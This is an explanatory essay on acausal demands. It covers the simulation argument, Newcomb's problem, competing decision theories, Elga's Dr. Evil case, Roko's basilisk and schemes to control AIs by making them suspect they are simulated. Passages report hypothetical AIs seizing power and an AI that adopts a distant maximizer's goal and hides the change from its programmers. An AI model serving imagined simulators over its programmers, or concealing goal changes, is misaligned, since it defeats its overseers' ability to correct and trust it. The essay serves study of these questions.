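# Whether worlds of naive agents could exist and be captured by acausal demands

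## What an acausal demand is and who counts as naive

An acausal demand is a demand from an agent that has no causal contact with its target, so neither can send the other a message or affect it in any other way. The target infers the demand by reasoning about what such an agent would want and what it would do to get it. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and people have argued about it mostly on mailing lists, blogs and forums.

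Suppose that a distant civilization discovers the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. According to the argument, if advanced civilizations run many detailed simulations of worlds like its own, then most minds with its experiences live inside simulations. The civilization's thinkers ask who would run these simulations and why. They conclude that somewhere out of reach there are simulators who want more paperclips to exist (the literature's stock example of a goal that nobody else shares) and who torment every simulated civilization that declines to make them. The civilization then devotes a tenth of its industry to making paperclips, although it has received no message from the simulators and never could.

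To get that far, it had to believe a good deal that is not in Bostrom's argument. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom claims only that at least one of three possibilities is true: nearly all civilizations die out before they can run such simulations, nearly all of those that could run them do not, or beings with experiences like ours almost certainly live in one. He adds that one can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis that we are simulated. The argument does not cover what the simulators want, so the paperclip-makers had to assume both the simulators' preferences and their readiness to punish.

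Besides holding this belief, the civilization had to choose to comply with the demand and give up a tenth of its industry. Its actions can reach the simulators only if its world is a simulation, in which case they are watching. Whether it should comply depends on the rule it uses to weigh that case against the case in which its world is unsimulated.

A real acausal demand also needs a demander, the agent that makes it. Simulating a civilization takes computing power, punishing it takes more, and the demander gains only paperclips in a place it will never see. So it must care about paperclips wherever they are, and it must know enough about its target to expect that the target will work out the demand and give in. Even if no such demander exists, a civilization that mistakenly believes in one and makes the bad choice to give in becomes a captured world, meaning one that makes its main decisions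 to satisfy acausal demands.

### Copies and boxes

The target civilization doesn't know whether it is the original, in its own unsimulated world, or a copy, a simulation of the original that has the same experiences. It could have a complete description of reality, with one original and nine copies marked on it, and still not know which of the ten it is. Philosophers call a belief about which person, place or time is one's own a self-locating belief.

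A decision theory determines how an agent should act on such a belief. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor has already studied her, and it put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

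Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the box. If she thinks the million is there with probability *q*, the closed box alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000 to her, and both boxes are worth that plus $1,000. So under CDT she takes both boxes, whatever *q* is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. She would be very happy to learn that she had taken only the closed box, because the predictor probably foresaw it. With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Under EDT, taking one box is better whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

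Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule that one should follow the policy that looked best before one learned one's situation. Here it leads to the same act as EDT, but the two differ if the closed box is made transparent. The chooser can then see whether it holds the million, which the predictor put there only if it foresaw that she would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million. An EDT chooser takes both boxes, because she already knows what is in them. The predictor will have foreseen this, so choosers like her seldom find the million. A UDT chooser leaves the $1,000, because that was the better policy to have when the predictor was deciding, and she usually gets the million. A chooser who follows functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, does the same because she treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor also ran when it modelled her.

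CDT is the most popular of these theories among working decision theorists, according to *Roko's basilisk*, a history on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, and the cryptographer Wei Dai then developed UDT.

An acausal demander has a role like the predictor's in Newcomb's problem. It considers what sort of agent the target is and then decides whether simulating that agent is worth the effort. That decision depends on the target's policy, much as whether the predictor fills the box depends on the chooser's policy.

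### Threats, offers and the first ten years

An acausal demand can be a threat or an offer. It is a threat if refusing leaves the target worse off, by the target's own values, than if the demander had never tried to influence it. It is an offer if accepting leaves the target better off than that baseline and refusing leaves it no worse off. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes an offer in which a future human civilization would simulate young AIs that have seized power, give ten real planets to each one that spares its simulated humans, and leave the others with a server to run on. The baseline can be harder to identify in other cases. If an AI is torturing a billion beings and proposes to stop in exchange for something, the proposal is a threat if the AI began the torture to get something for stopping, and an offer if it enjoys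 torture and would have done it anyway. The distinction matters for refusal policies, which are settled dispositions not to give in to threats. An agent holds such a policy because it removes others' reason to threaten it, but applying the policy to offers would only discourage others from making offers that benefit it.

The earliest version that Matolcsi knows of mixes the two. In 2007 Rolf Nelson asked, on the SL4 mailing list, what a person living then could do about a rogue AI in 2040 that was about to consume the Earth to calculate some quantity C to 400 decimal places. He proposed publicly promising that, if a friendly AI arrived instead, he would ask it around 2050 to build a copy of the rogue with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and to run the copy until it had to decide whether to destroy mankind. If it chose to, he would shut it down before it could calculate C; otherwise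 he would let it finish. The rogue of 2040 would have read the whole internet, including the promise, and could not tell whether it was the original or the copy. Nelson then strengthened the scheme by promising to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best on the rogue, and to keep that one.

Nelson called this deterrence, but by the baseline test it looks more like an offer, at least to an AI that cares only that somebody calculates C. If Nelson had promised nothing, no copy would have existed in the friendly world and nobody there would have calculated C, so pulling the plug takes away nothing that the rogue would otherwise have had.

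In Stuart Armstrong's 2010 boxed AI story, a superintelligent AI is sealed in a computer and can only compute and talk to its guard, Dave. It threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. Dave does not care about copies. The AI replies that it will place every copy in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and asks how certain he is that he is outside the box. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* retells the story with a million copies, so only one of the million and one listeners is the real guard. It concludes that all of them, including the real one, will probably want to obey.

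Strictly speaking, the boxed AI in Armstrong's story makes an ordinary demand, since it tells Dave what it wants. The demand would be acausal if the screen were off and Dave worked out the whole argument himself, as a clever enough guard could. The Slate Star Codex essay, published partly as an April Fools' joke, describes an acausal demand that mostly replaces the threat with a reward. In it, a union of superintelligences simulates mortals from worlds it cannot touch and may give a kind of afterlife to those who did its will.

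In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument that made the subject notorious. He suggested that a future benevolent superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them. The threat of punishment would push people to donate, which would bring the superintelligence about sooner. The causal separation ran in only one direction. Donors could help create the AI, but it could not influence their earlier decisions, so they had to infer what it would do. Roko presented this as a reason not to build such an AI. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years, and the ban drew far more attention to the idea than the post had. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument. According to LessWrong, most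 of them rejected it at the time. Yudkowsky thought that such a threat faced "some pretty huge obstacles", chiefly that the AI would gain nothing by carrying it out.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) revived the idea as a safety measure called "anthropic capture". The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* defines this as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and therefore tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Matolcsi's later scheme also works by rewards.

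Yudkowsky's 2016 pages treat the same mechanism as a risk for people building an AI. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example of a threat. An AI imagines what a paperclip maximizer would do and concludes that something very bad will happen unless it immediately adopts the maximizer's goal and hides the change from its programmers. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) describes a method that need not involve a threat or an offer. If a local AI's goals refer to the causes of what it senses, such as the programmers behind its keyboard input, a distant superintelligence can run so many copies of similar AIs that the local one can no longer be sure its input comes from programmers. The local AI may then serve the superintelligence instead of its programmers. Arbital recommends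 designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all.

### Naive agents

A naive agent takes it as given that somebody targets it, ignores the effect of its own policy on whether anybody does, and does worse by its own values as a result. The paperclip case needs a definition that separates good bargains from bad ones, because an agent can sometimes gain by handing over its industry to beings it has never met.

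Suppose, for illustration, that there are nine copies for each original. Complying with the demand takes 10 units of whatever a civilization values, and a copy that refuses loses 50 units as punishment. A civilization that simply assumes the copies exist concludes that it has a 9/10 chance of being one. It therefore expects to lose 9/10 × 50 = 45 units by refusing and 10 by complying, so it complies. Whether it should have complied depends on something it left out of this calculation.

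| The civilization's policy | Demander simulates only those who would pay | Demander simulates and punishes regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | loses 10 | loses 10 |
| Refuse | loses nothing, since there are no copies | loses 45 on average |

The payer is naive when it faces a demander of the kind in the middle column. Its readiness to pay made it worth simulating, and a civilization with the same values but a different policy keeps its 10 units. If the demander would go ahead whatever its target was like, the same reasoning leads to the right act and causes no loss, so the payer is not naive.

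A defender of CDT may object that even in the middle column, a payer that really has been simulated does best to pay, and that the demander is penalizing it for being rational. People also say that agents who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leave with $1,000 are penalized for being rational. This objection is about which decision theory is rational, but whether an agent is naive depends only on whether its way of choosing loses it something it wants.

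The clearest cases of sensible obedience involve offers. Under Matolcsi's terms, an AI that wants paperclips gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should accept if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above one in eleven. Obeying a threat can also be defensible. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2004 that a villain named Dr. Evil ought to surrender if he learns that he may be a duplicate whom his enemies will torture unless he surrenders. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted the similarity to his own scheme and doubted that Elga would actually surrender in that situation.

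Refusing a demand can also be irrational, but it isn't always. In a companion post, Nelson listed ways in which an AI might turn out to be impossible to deter. It might destroy the world before considering that the world could be a simulation, or its reasoning might wrongly rule that out. Its makers might have given it an axiom that its world is real, or it might have evolved the working rule "I will act as though I am not in a Simulation". Nelson counted all of these as irrational because AIs in that position would, on average, achieve their own goals better if they took the possibility of being simulated seriously. He did not say the same of an AI with a built-in goal of never letting rewards or punishments manipulate it, even at the expense of its other goals. That AI would behave just like the one with the evolved rule, but refusing would satisfy one of its goals. Similarly, an agent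 that cares only about the unsimulated world, and not at all about what happens to copies, can ignore a threat to torture them without making a mistake.

Other agents are safe because they never think of acausal demands. According to Arbital, the danger is absent to the extent that an agent cannot model a dangerous distant mind, or cannot consider the decision theories under which that mind's intentions would matter. A species that never thought of the simulation argument would not give in to any acausal demand, but it would also miss every acausal offer.

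## How simulated copies give an agent a reason to obey

A demander cannot reach the original agent, but it can do what it likes to a simulated copy. An agent that might be one of the copies therefore has a selfish reason to obey. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) is the standard defence of taking that possibility seriously.

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which never sends false or misleading messages. The PDF has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

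If Dr. Evil is sure of who he is, he can launch the bomb, since he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But Dup also remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, and would be just as sure that he is Dr. Evil. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is Dr. Evil or Dup, and should therefore surrender. In this story, as in the boxed AI story, the threat arrives in a message, but the target of an acausal demand would have to work all this out without one.

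### The argument for equal credence

This verdict rests on Elga's principle of Indifference, under which similar predicaments deserve equal credence, meaning an equal degree of belief. A predicament here is the situation of being a particular person at a particular time in a fully specified world. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Elga rejects as absurd a stronger principle without the same-world condition, because it would require everyone to think it as likely as not that they are a brain in a vat in some other possible world.

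He argues for Indifference with a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake up with the same experiences. To show that Al should be evenly divided about which of them he is, Elga adds a coin toss. The coin has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and the researchers make the duplicate either way. He then makes three claims about Al's confidence in heads:

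- When Al wakes up, it should be 10 per cent, since he has learned nothing about the toss.
- If he then learned that he is Al, it should stay at 10 per cent, since the toss had no bearing on the duplication.
- If he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should also stay at 10 per cent.

These claims imply that Al should be 50 per cent confident that he is Al. "Heads and Al" must be one-ninth as likely as each of "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate", so the two tails possibilities are equally likely, at 45 per cent each. "Heads and Al" then gets 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and duplicate".

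The last claim on the list is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers let only one of the two wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma; if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga thinks he should still be 10 per cent confident of heads, because he has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss. He would be wrong to think "I made it!", since somebody was going to wake with these memories however the coin landed.

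This defence seems to assume its own conclusion. Suppose that Al would wake from an ordinary duplication 90 per cent confident that he is Al, because he gives some weight to his memories. "Heads and Al" then has a probability of 9 per cent (10 per cent × 90 per cent), and so does "tails and duplicate" (90 per cent × 10 per cent). In the coma case he learns that one of these two is true, so his confidence in heads should rise from 10 to 50 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent only if he started out 50 per cent confident that he is Al. One can avoid the circularity by taking the claim about the coma case as a premise, but then the argument will persuade only people who already find that claim plausible.

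### Risk, uncertainty and infinitely many duplicates

Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), objects to the principle itself. He uses a distinction drawn by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A proposition is risky if we have good reason to give it a particular probability, as with a roulette wheel, and uncertain if we don't, as with the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks that Elga treats Al's identity as risky when it is uncertain, and that ignorance about who one is doesn't justify a probability as precise as one half.

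Weatherson replies to the coma case with the example of a horse race with six runners. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses, so for her the chance that the die landed on two is one in six. Then she hears Mack celebrating and learns that his horse won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was, so her precise one in six becomes vague. In the same way, waking up ties the coin to the question of whether the sleeper is Al. Weatherson grants that Al has no reason to raise or lower his confidence in heads, but denies that this is a reason for it to stay exactly where it was.

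He also shows that the principle creates a problem when there may be infinitely many duplicates. Dr. Evil tells a woman called Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and given each a serial number. By Indifference, each number is equally likely to be hers, so each must have probability zero. The probabilities then add up to zero, but they should add up to one because she is certain to have some number.

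In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was before the roll, and rolls once for both. He keeps going, doubling the number of duplicates each round, until he rolls a six. Each Odysseus faces a roll with a one-in-six chance of torture. But whenever the process stops, more than half of all the Odysseuses have been tortured: one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven, and so on. An Odysseus who counts duplicates therefore estimates a much higher chance of torture than one who considers only the die.

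Weatherson would replace the precise probability of one half with a range, the same for each of the two hypotheses, such as 20 to 80 per cent. If torture is ten times as bad for Dr. Evil as surrender, he should surrender whenever his chance of being Dup is above one in eleven. The whole range is above that, so he should still surrender. If torture is only twice as bad, the threshold is one in three, which falls inside the range, so the range doesn't settle what he should do. A demander can often overcome this vagueness by threatening something worse. Adding copies may not help, since treating all the candidates alike doesn't require the target to narrow its range as their number grows. If the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, it gives the target no guidance.

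Some philosophers would say that Dr. Evil can remain certain of who he is. On their externalist view, a person's evidence depends partly on how he is connected to the world, so the real Dr. Evil may have evidence that Dup lacks even though everything looks the same to both. Weatherson mentions this view without relying on it. Without this view, it is hard to explain why Dr. Evil should ignore the PDF. Even if nobody has proved that equal credence is compulsory, it is still a reasonable default when there is no evidence either way, and a population could act on it.

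### How many copies it takes

Suppose that a selfish agent knows there are *N* copies and one original, and thinks it equally likely to be any of them. Obeying costs the original an amount *C* and costs a copy nothing, because a copy has nothing real to hand over. A copy that refuses loses *L*. The agent is a copy with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), so refusing costs it *L* × *N*/(*N* + 1) on average. It is the original with probability 1/(*N* + 1), so obeying costs it *C*/(*N* + 1). It does better to obey when

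*N* × *L* > *C*.

If the punishment is a loss of 10 and obeying costs the original 5,000, the demander needs more than 500 copies.

| Copies | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from obeying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.90 | 49.50 | Refuse |
| 500 | 9.98 | 9.98 | Either |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 5.00 | Obey |

Adding simulated copies hardly changes the agent's average loss from refusing, but it lowers the average loss from obeying, because the agent becomes less likely to be the original, who would have to make the sacrifice. A mild punishment can therefore extract a large sacrifice from an original that the demander will never interact with.

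If each copy also loses an amount *K* by obeying, the condition becomes *N* × (*L* − *K*) > *C*. A punishment smaller than *K* then gives the agent no reason to obey, however many copies there are. In the earlier paperclip example, the left side is 9 × (50 − 10) = 360 and the right side is 10.

The target can also create copies to protect itself. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have installed hundreds of brains in vats in advance, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. On reading the PDF's message, he would then think that he was probably one of those brains. The PDF could have made thousands of brains facing torture for not surrendering, and Dr. Evil could have made millions of his own. Elga admits that he is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on a "brain race". Similarly, a target of acausal demands that believes in two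 demanders with opposite wishes has to multiply the number of copies by the severity of the punishment on each side and compare the results, which may cancel out.

All these calculations assume that the copies exist. Dr. Evil can assume this because the PDF never lies, but the target of an acausal demand can only guess whether they exist. Indifference doesn't help it, since a world with copies and a world without them are different possible worlds. Let *c* be the probability it assigns to the copies existing before considering how many agents each world contains. What it should do next depends on a long-running dispute about self-locating belief.

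On one view, thirding, a world becomes more probable in proportion to the number of agents in it who have the target's experiences. Obeying then makes sense if *c* × *N* × *L* > *C*. With a 1 per cent chance that the copies exist (*c*), a loss of 10 from punishment (*L*) and a cost of obeying of 5,000 (*C*), the demander needs more than 50,000 copies (*N*), so it can make up for the target's doubt by running more of them. On a rival view, double halfing, merely having those experiences does not change *c*. The target then has at least a 99 per cent chance of being an original, however many copies the demander would run, so obeying makes sense only if the loss from punishment exceeds 495,000.

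In *Simulation expectation* (2021), Teruji Thomas argues that he is much more likely to be in a simulation than at the ground level of reality. Even so, he urges caution about assuming that finding many actual simulations would raise one's odds of being in one.

### Rewards, punishments and stakes

A selfish agent cares about what happens to itself, whichever of the candidates it turns out to be. An agent that wants as many resources as possible put to some use, wherever they are, is much harder to capture with rewards. Suppose a demander asks such an agent for 500 million units and gives each obedient copy 1,000 real units in the demander's own world. The agent breaks even when there are 500,000 copies, at which point the demander is giving away 500 million units. Offering 10,000 units to each of 50,000 copies comes to the same total. Whatever the terms, the demander has to give at least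 as many units in exchange as it asks for, and it also has to use resources to run the simulations.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a critic of such schemes, also argues that simulators can't get half a universe from an AI if they give its simulated counterparts less than half a universe. Matolcsi accepts this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, so he asks for only one planet and offers ten in return. He can accept that trade because people live on the planet he wants.

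Rewards are more effective with an agent whose wants are limited. An AI that cares only about its own survival or about finishing some bounded task would value a guarantee of survival far more than an extra planet. A large civilization could keep a small AI running with almost none of its resources. Matolcsi would ask much more of such an AI in return. A simulated AI would be sure to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, but would have a 50 per cent chance if it merely left the humans alone and at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them unnecessarily.

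Threats can take even fewer resources than offers. A punishment can do harm far out of proportion to the resources it uses, since running a mind in agony need not take more computing power than running a happy one. The demander also doesn't have to carry out a threat if the copies give in, whereas it has to provide what it offered if they accept. In the example with a loss of 10 per copy and a demand for 5,000, a demander that could run each copy for one unit would need 501 copies and would use 501 units to obtain 5,000. Threats of pain only work on agents that mind pain. If the target cares only about paperclips, the demander would have to find some paperclips in its own world and threaten to melt them. Agents also have a reason to adopt a policy of refusing threats that they don't have for offers.

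In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi gives another reason why the size of the prize matters. An agent should weight each possibility by both its probability and how much depends on the agent's choice there. If the agent's world is real, its decision may settle the future of a large part of a universe, whereas in a simulation that takes little compute to run, its decision affects only the small share of resources that the simulators have set aside for it. Imagine a million copies whose choices control one unit each, and an original whose choice controls a billion. Each agent is almost certainly a copy, but the original's choice controls a thousand times more than all the copies' choices combined. An agent that values total resources should therefore act as if it were the original.

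Matolcsi applies this to himself. He believes he is probably in a simulation, perhaps one that will end when he finishes writing, and he thinks there is a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky first. Yet he would turn down a $100 bet that the message will appear, because money would be worthless to him if he were about to be switched off. It would be worth most in the real world, where he could spend it on helping humanity survive, so he bets almost as if he were certain he lived there.

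Matolcsi allows that some simulations may be huge, or that simulators may give rewards in the outer world, and these stakes do count. The condition for obeying still applies, with *L* standing for whatever a copy stands to gain or lose, so copies with nothing at stake add nothing to the left side. This protects agents that care about the world at large, but not an agent that only wants to avoid pain, since pain is just as bad in a simulation that takes little compute. Matolcsi says he has no good answer for selfish people, and suspects that the ordinary idea of selfishness may not be coherent once there are copies. An AI built to report only probabilities would also lack this protection.

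### Aiming at the right target

Unlike the PDF, which copied a known agent, an acausal demander has never seen its target and must guess which agents exist. Soares thinks that this defeats most such schemes. He compares the problem to a gas that started in one corner of a chamber and has long since spread out. Anyone can write down an arrangement of particles that looks right, but it is vastly harder to pick out the arrangements that would return to the corner if time ran in reverse. Similarly, a demander can simulate any number of plausible civilizations, but hardly any of them will be ones that physics has produced.

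The number of simulations the demander needs doubles with each yes-or-no question about the target that its guess leaves open. With 30 open questions, there are about a billion candidates, and a thousand simulations spread evenly over them give any particular original a one-in-a-million chance of having a copy. The demander would have to run something like a billion simulations for a real target to think it was probably a copy. Offers raise a related problem, because the simulators also have to guess what the target wants. Matolcsi reports the objection that some AIs might like paperclips and others giant gold obelisks.

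Matolcsi replies that the simulators don't need to copy a particular AI. Suppose there are only two AIs, one real and one in a simulation run by aliens, and both know this. One wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds look quite different. Each learns that Matolcsi's ten-for-one terms apply to it. He expects both to give up a planet because neither can tell whether it is real or simulated, even though neither is a copy of the other. The simulators don't have to guess what the simulated AI wants either, since they can observe it and reward the AI with planets.

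He supports this with a calculation. Suppose half of all civilizations lose control to an AI, and each of the others later runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated AI takeovers for every real one, so a young AI that knows only this should think there is a two-thirds chance it is in a simulation. It will also notice many details, such as the strength of gravity and the number of eyes its makers have. If it can't tell whether these details are more typical of real or simulated worlds, they shouldn't change its estimate.

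Indifference applies only to agents whose experiences are exactly alike, so this reply also needs the assumption that differences between agents can be ignored when they carry no information about who is simulated. That seems right in simple cases. If a demander made nine copies of someone and gave each a freckle in a random place, it would be odd for the original to feel safe because nobody else had a freckle exactly where hers was.

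Soares answers that a well-designed AI would initially give more probability to simpler explanations of what it sees. To explain its observations as real history, it has to specify only that history, while explaining them as a simulation requires specifying a history that contains simulators and also which of their countless possible simulations it is in. He therefore thinks the simulation explanation starts out exponentially less likely. Matolcsi thinks that picking out a server on some distant planet takes no more information than picking out the Earth. If Matolcsi is right, a demander can capture an agent by simulating something roughly like it, but if Soares is right, it can capture only agents that it already knows a great deal about or that don't reason as he describes.

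### Whether a copy could tell

The scheme fails if agents can reliably tell whether they are copies. A copy that knew it was a copy would obey if obeying benefited it, but the original would know it was the original and have no reason to obey. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) divides this worry into whether a perfect simulation is impossible in principle and whether it is impossible in practice.

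Kovarik and colleagues study two programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before choosing, the programs watch a simulation of themselves in the same position. The simulated programs have first watched a simulation of their own, and so on. At each level there is a 1 per cent chance that no further simulation runs, which keeps the chain finite. A program that is about to choose therefore has only a 1 per cent chance of being the real one. Defecting is beneficial only in reality, and a defection in a simulation makes the players above it defect in return, so both programs can have good reason to cooperate. The same arrangement can also support extortion, the paper adds. For instance, one player could demand that the other let itself be cheated whenever the number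 of simulations it has seen is divisible by ten.

They see no obstacle in principle to simulating the surroundings of programs like these. A program receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulator can supply the same bits. People already test simple programs in simulated settings that the programs can't distinguish from real use. Someone who believes that consciousness can't be simulated might claim to know from his own experience that he is real, but this argument wouldn't help an AI that runs on the same computer whether its surroundings are real or simulated.

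How hard it is to simulate an agent convincingly depends largely on how much of the world the agent interacts with. In an easy case described by Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob authorize a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each submits a program that reads a list of numbers and returns an amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its answer will decide the real donation. But if the programs had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with the amount of interaction. A civilization with telescopes and particle accelerators would be far harder to simulate convincingly than a program with a bank account.

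A civilization also starts with less reason than a program to suspect that it is simulated. A program can know that people simulate programs like it, so it is unsure only of its own place in a world it otherwise understands. A civilization that discovered it was simulated would have to revise its whole picture of reality, and would still not know who was running the simulation or what their world was like.

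Even an imperfect test would help the target. Suppose it exposes 99 per cent of copies and never mistakes an original for a copy. An agent that passes can ignore all but 1 per cent of the copies, so a demander who needed just over 500 copies without the test needs just over 50,000 with it.

A demander has two ways around this. It can use real planets, as Matolcsi suggests for the worst case, letting life evolve and build AI while tiny robots watch. The inhabitants would find no flaws in the physics because it would be real. The demander can also require a decision before the target is able to run a good test. Under Matolcsi's terms, an AI receives its ten planets only if it binds itself never to harm humans, and it must do so before it is clever enough to find out where it is. An AI that starts investigating first counts as having refused. An AI that accepts will become more confident that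 its world is real as its territory grows, since simulators would be unlikely to simulate one so large, but it will already be bound.

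## Which decision theories give in and which refuse

In the paperclip demand, an agent that obeys loses 10 units, a copy that refuses loses 50, and there are nine copies for each original. If the demander runs those copies regardless of what its target is like, an agent should obey under any of the main theories. The theories differ when the demander studies its targets first and simulates only the ones it expects to obey.

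### CDT agents who suspect they are copies

A CDT agent never tries to bargain with a distant demander, because it doesn't believe that its choice can affect what the demander has already predicted. But the demander can still influence it by rewarding or punishing copies of it. If the agent thinks it is probably a copy, it expects obeying to cause a good result and refusing to cause a bad one, so under CDT it should obey.

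Experience may not teach an agent to stop giving in, either. An agent that obeys in the hope of a reward will notice if the reward never comes, but by then it may have done something irreversible. If it obeys a threat, it doesn't learn whether the threat was real, because a demander has to punish only agents that refuse.

The suspicion of being a copy also changes what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might work by simulating the chooser, who can't tell whether she is the simulation. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal suggested this in 2005 and 2006, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through the numbers. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, a gain of $1,000,000. If she is real, taking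 one box costs her $1,000. On average she gains $499,500 by taking one box, so CDT recommends it, though CDT is usually thought to recommend taking both.

This argument works only if the simulated chooser cares about money that only the real one will receive. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that makes the same argument, says that the argument may fail for this reason. An acausal demand doesn't need this assumption, because the demander punishes the simulated chooser itself.

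Cooper and colleagues ask how far self-locating belief can bring CDT into line with the policy that would have looked best in advance. They count a policy as acceptable under CDT if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that the best advance policy is always acceptable when the other agents are exact copies and the agent reasons by thirding. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to imperfect predictors and to agents that merely resemble each other, as long as the others' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy.

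CDT can also allow worse policies. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does but has to decide twice, the second time after a drug makes her forget her first decision. Dorothea does best by cooperating with a probability of about 88 per cent, and CDT allows that. It also allows her to always defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 36 per cent, which is the worst possible policy.

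The same thing can happen with a demand. Suppose a demander runs one test copy of its target to see whether the target would give in. If the test copy gives in, the demander runs nine more copies as hostages and punishes any that refuse. A selfish CDT civilization that expects to give in will conclude that the hostages exist and that it has a nine in eleven chance of being one, so it gives in. One that expects to refuse will conclude that there are no hostages and that it has nothing to gain by giving in, so it refuses. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. CDT doesn't determine which one a civilization starts with, and a civilization that starts out expecting to give in is naive.

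CDT no longer matches the best advance policy in some cases where a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes another agent's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues report that in some of these cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make the best policy acceptable. Their guarantee does not cover a demander with a strict cut-off, who threatens every target that is more than 90 per cent likely to pay and ignores the rest.

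### Taking money from causal decision theorists

An agent that follows CDT can lose money even if it doesn't believe in copies of itself. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Any box he buys contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents.

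A CDT buyer takes a box anyway. Whatever the seller predicted, she filled at least one box, so his probabilities that each box is full must add up to at least 1. He must therefore think that at least one box has a 50 per cent chance or better of holding $3, so he values it at $1.50 or more. Under CDT he can't treat his choice as evidence that the box is empty, although he will think it probably is as soon as he has paid.

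In a second version, the loss is certain. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

A CDT buyer could try to protect himself by being unpredictable, but people are bad at this, and a seller who adjusts the prize needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer that is itself a program has no defence against a seller who can read its code. Tossing a coin would help the buyer, unless the seller can see him do it and empties the boxes when he does.

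Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider ways to repair the theory. A buyer could judge each purchase by its worst case instead of settling on a single probability for each box. He would then buy neither box, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Alternatively, on Tuesday he could follow the policy CDT would have had him choose on Monday. That saves him the 20 cents, but he still loses money on average if there is no Monday offer.

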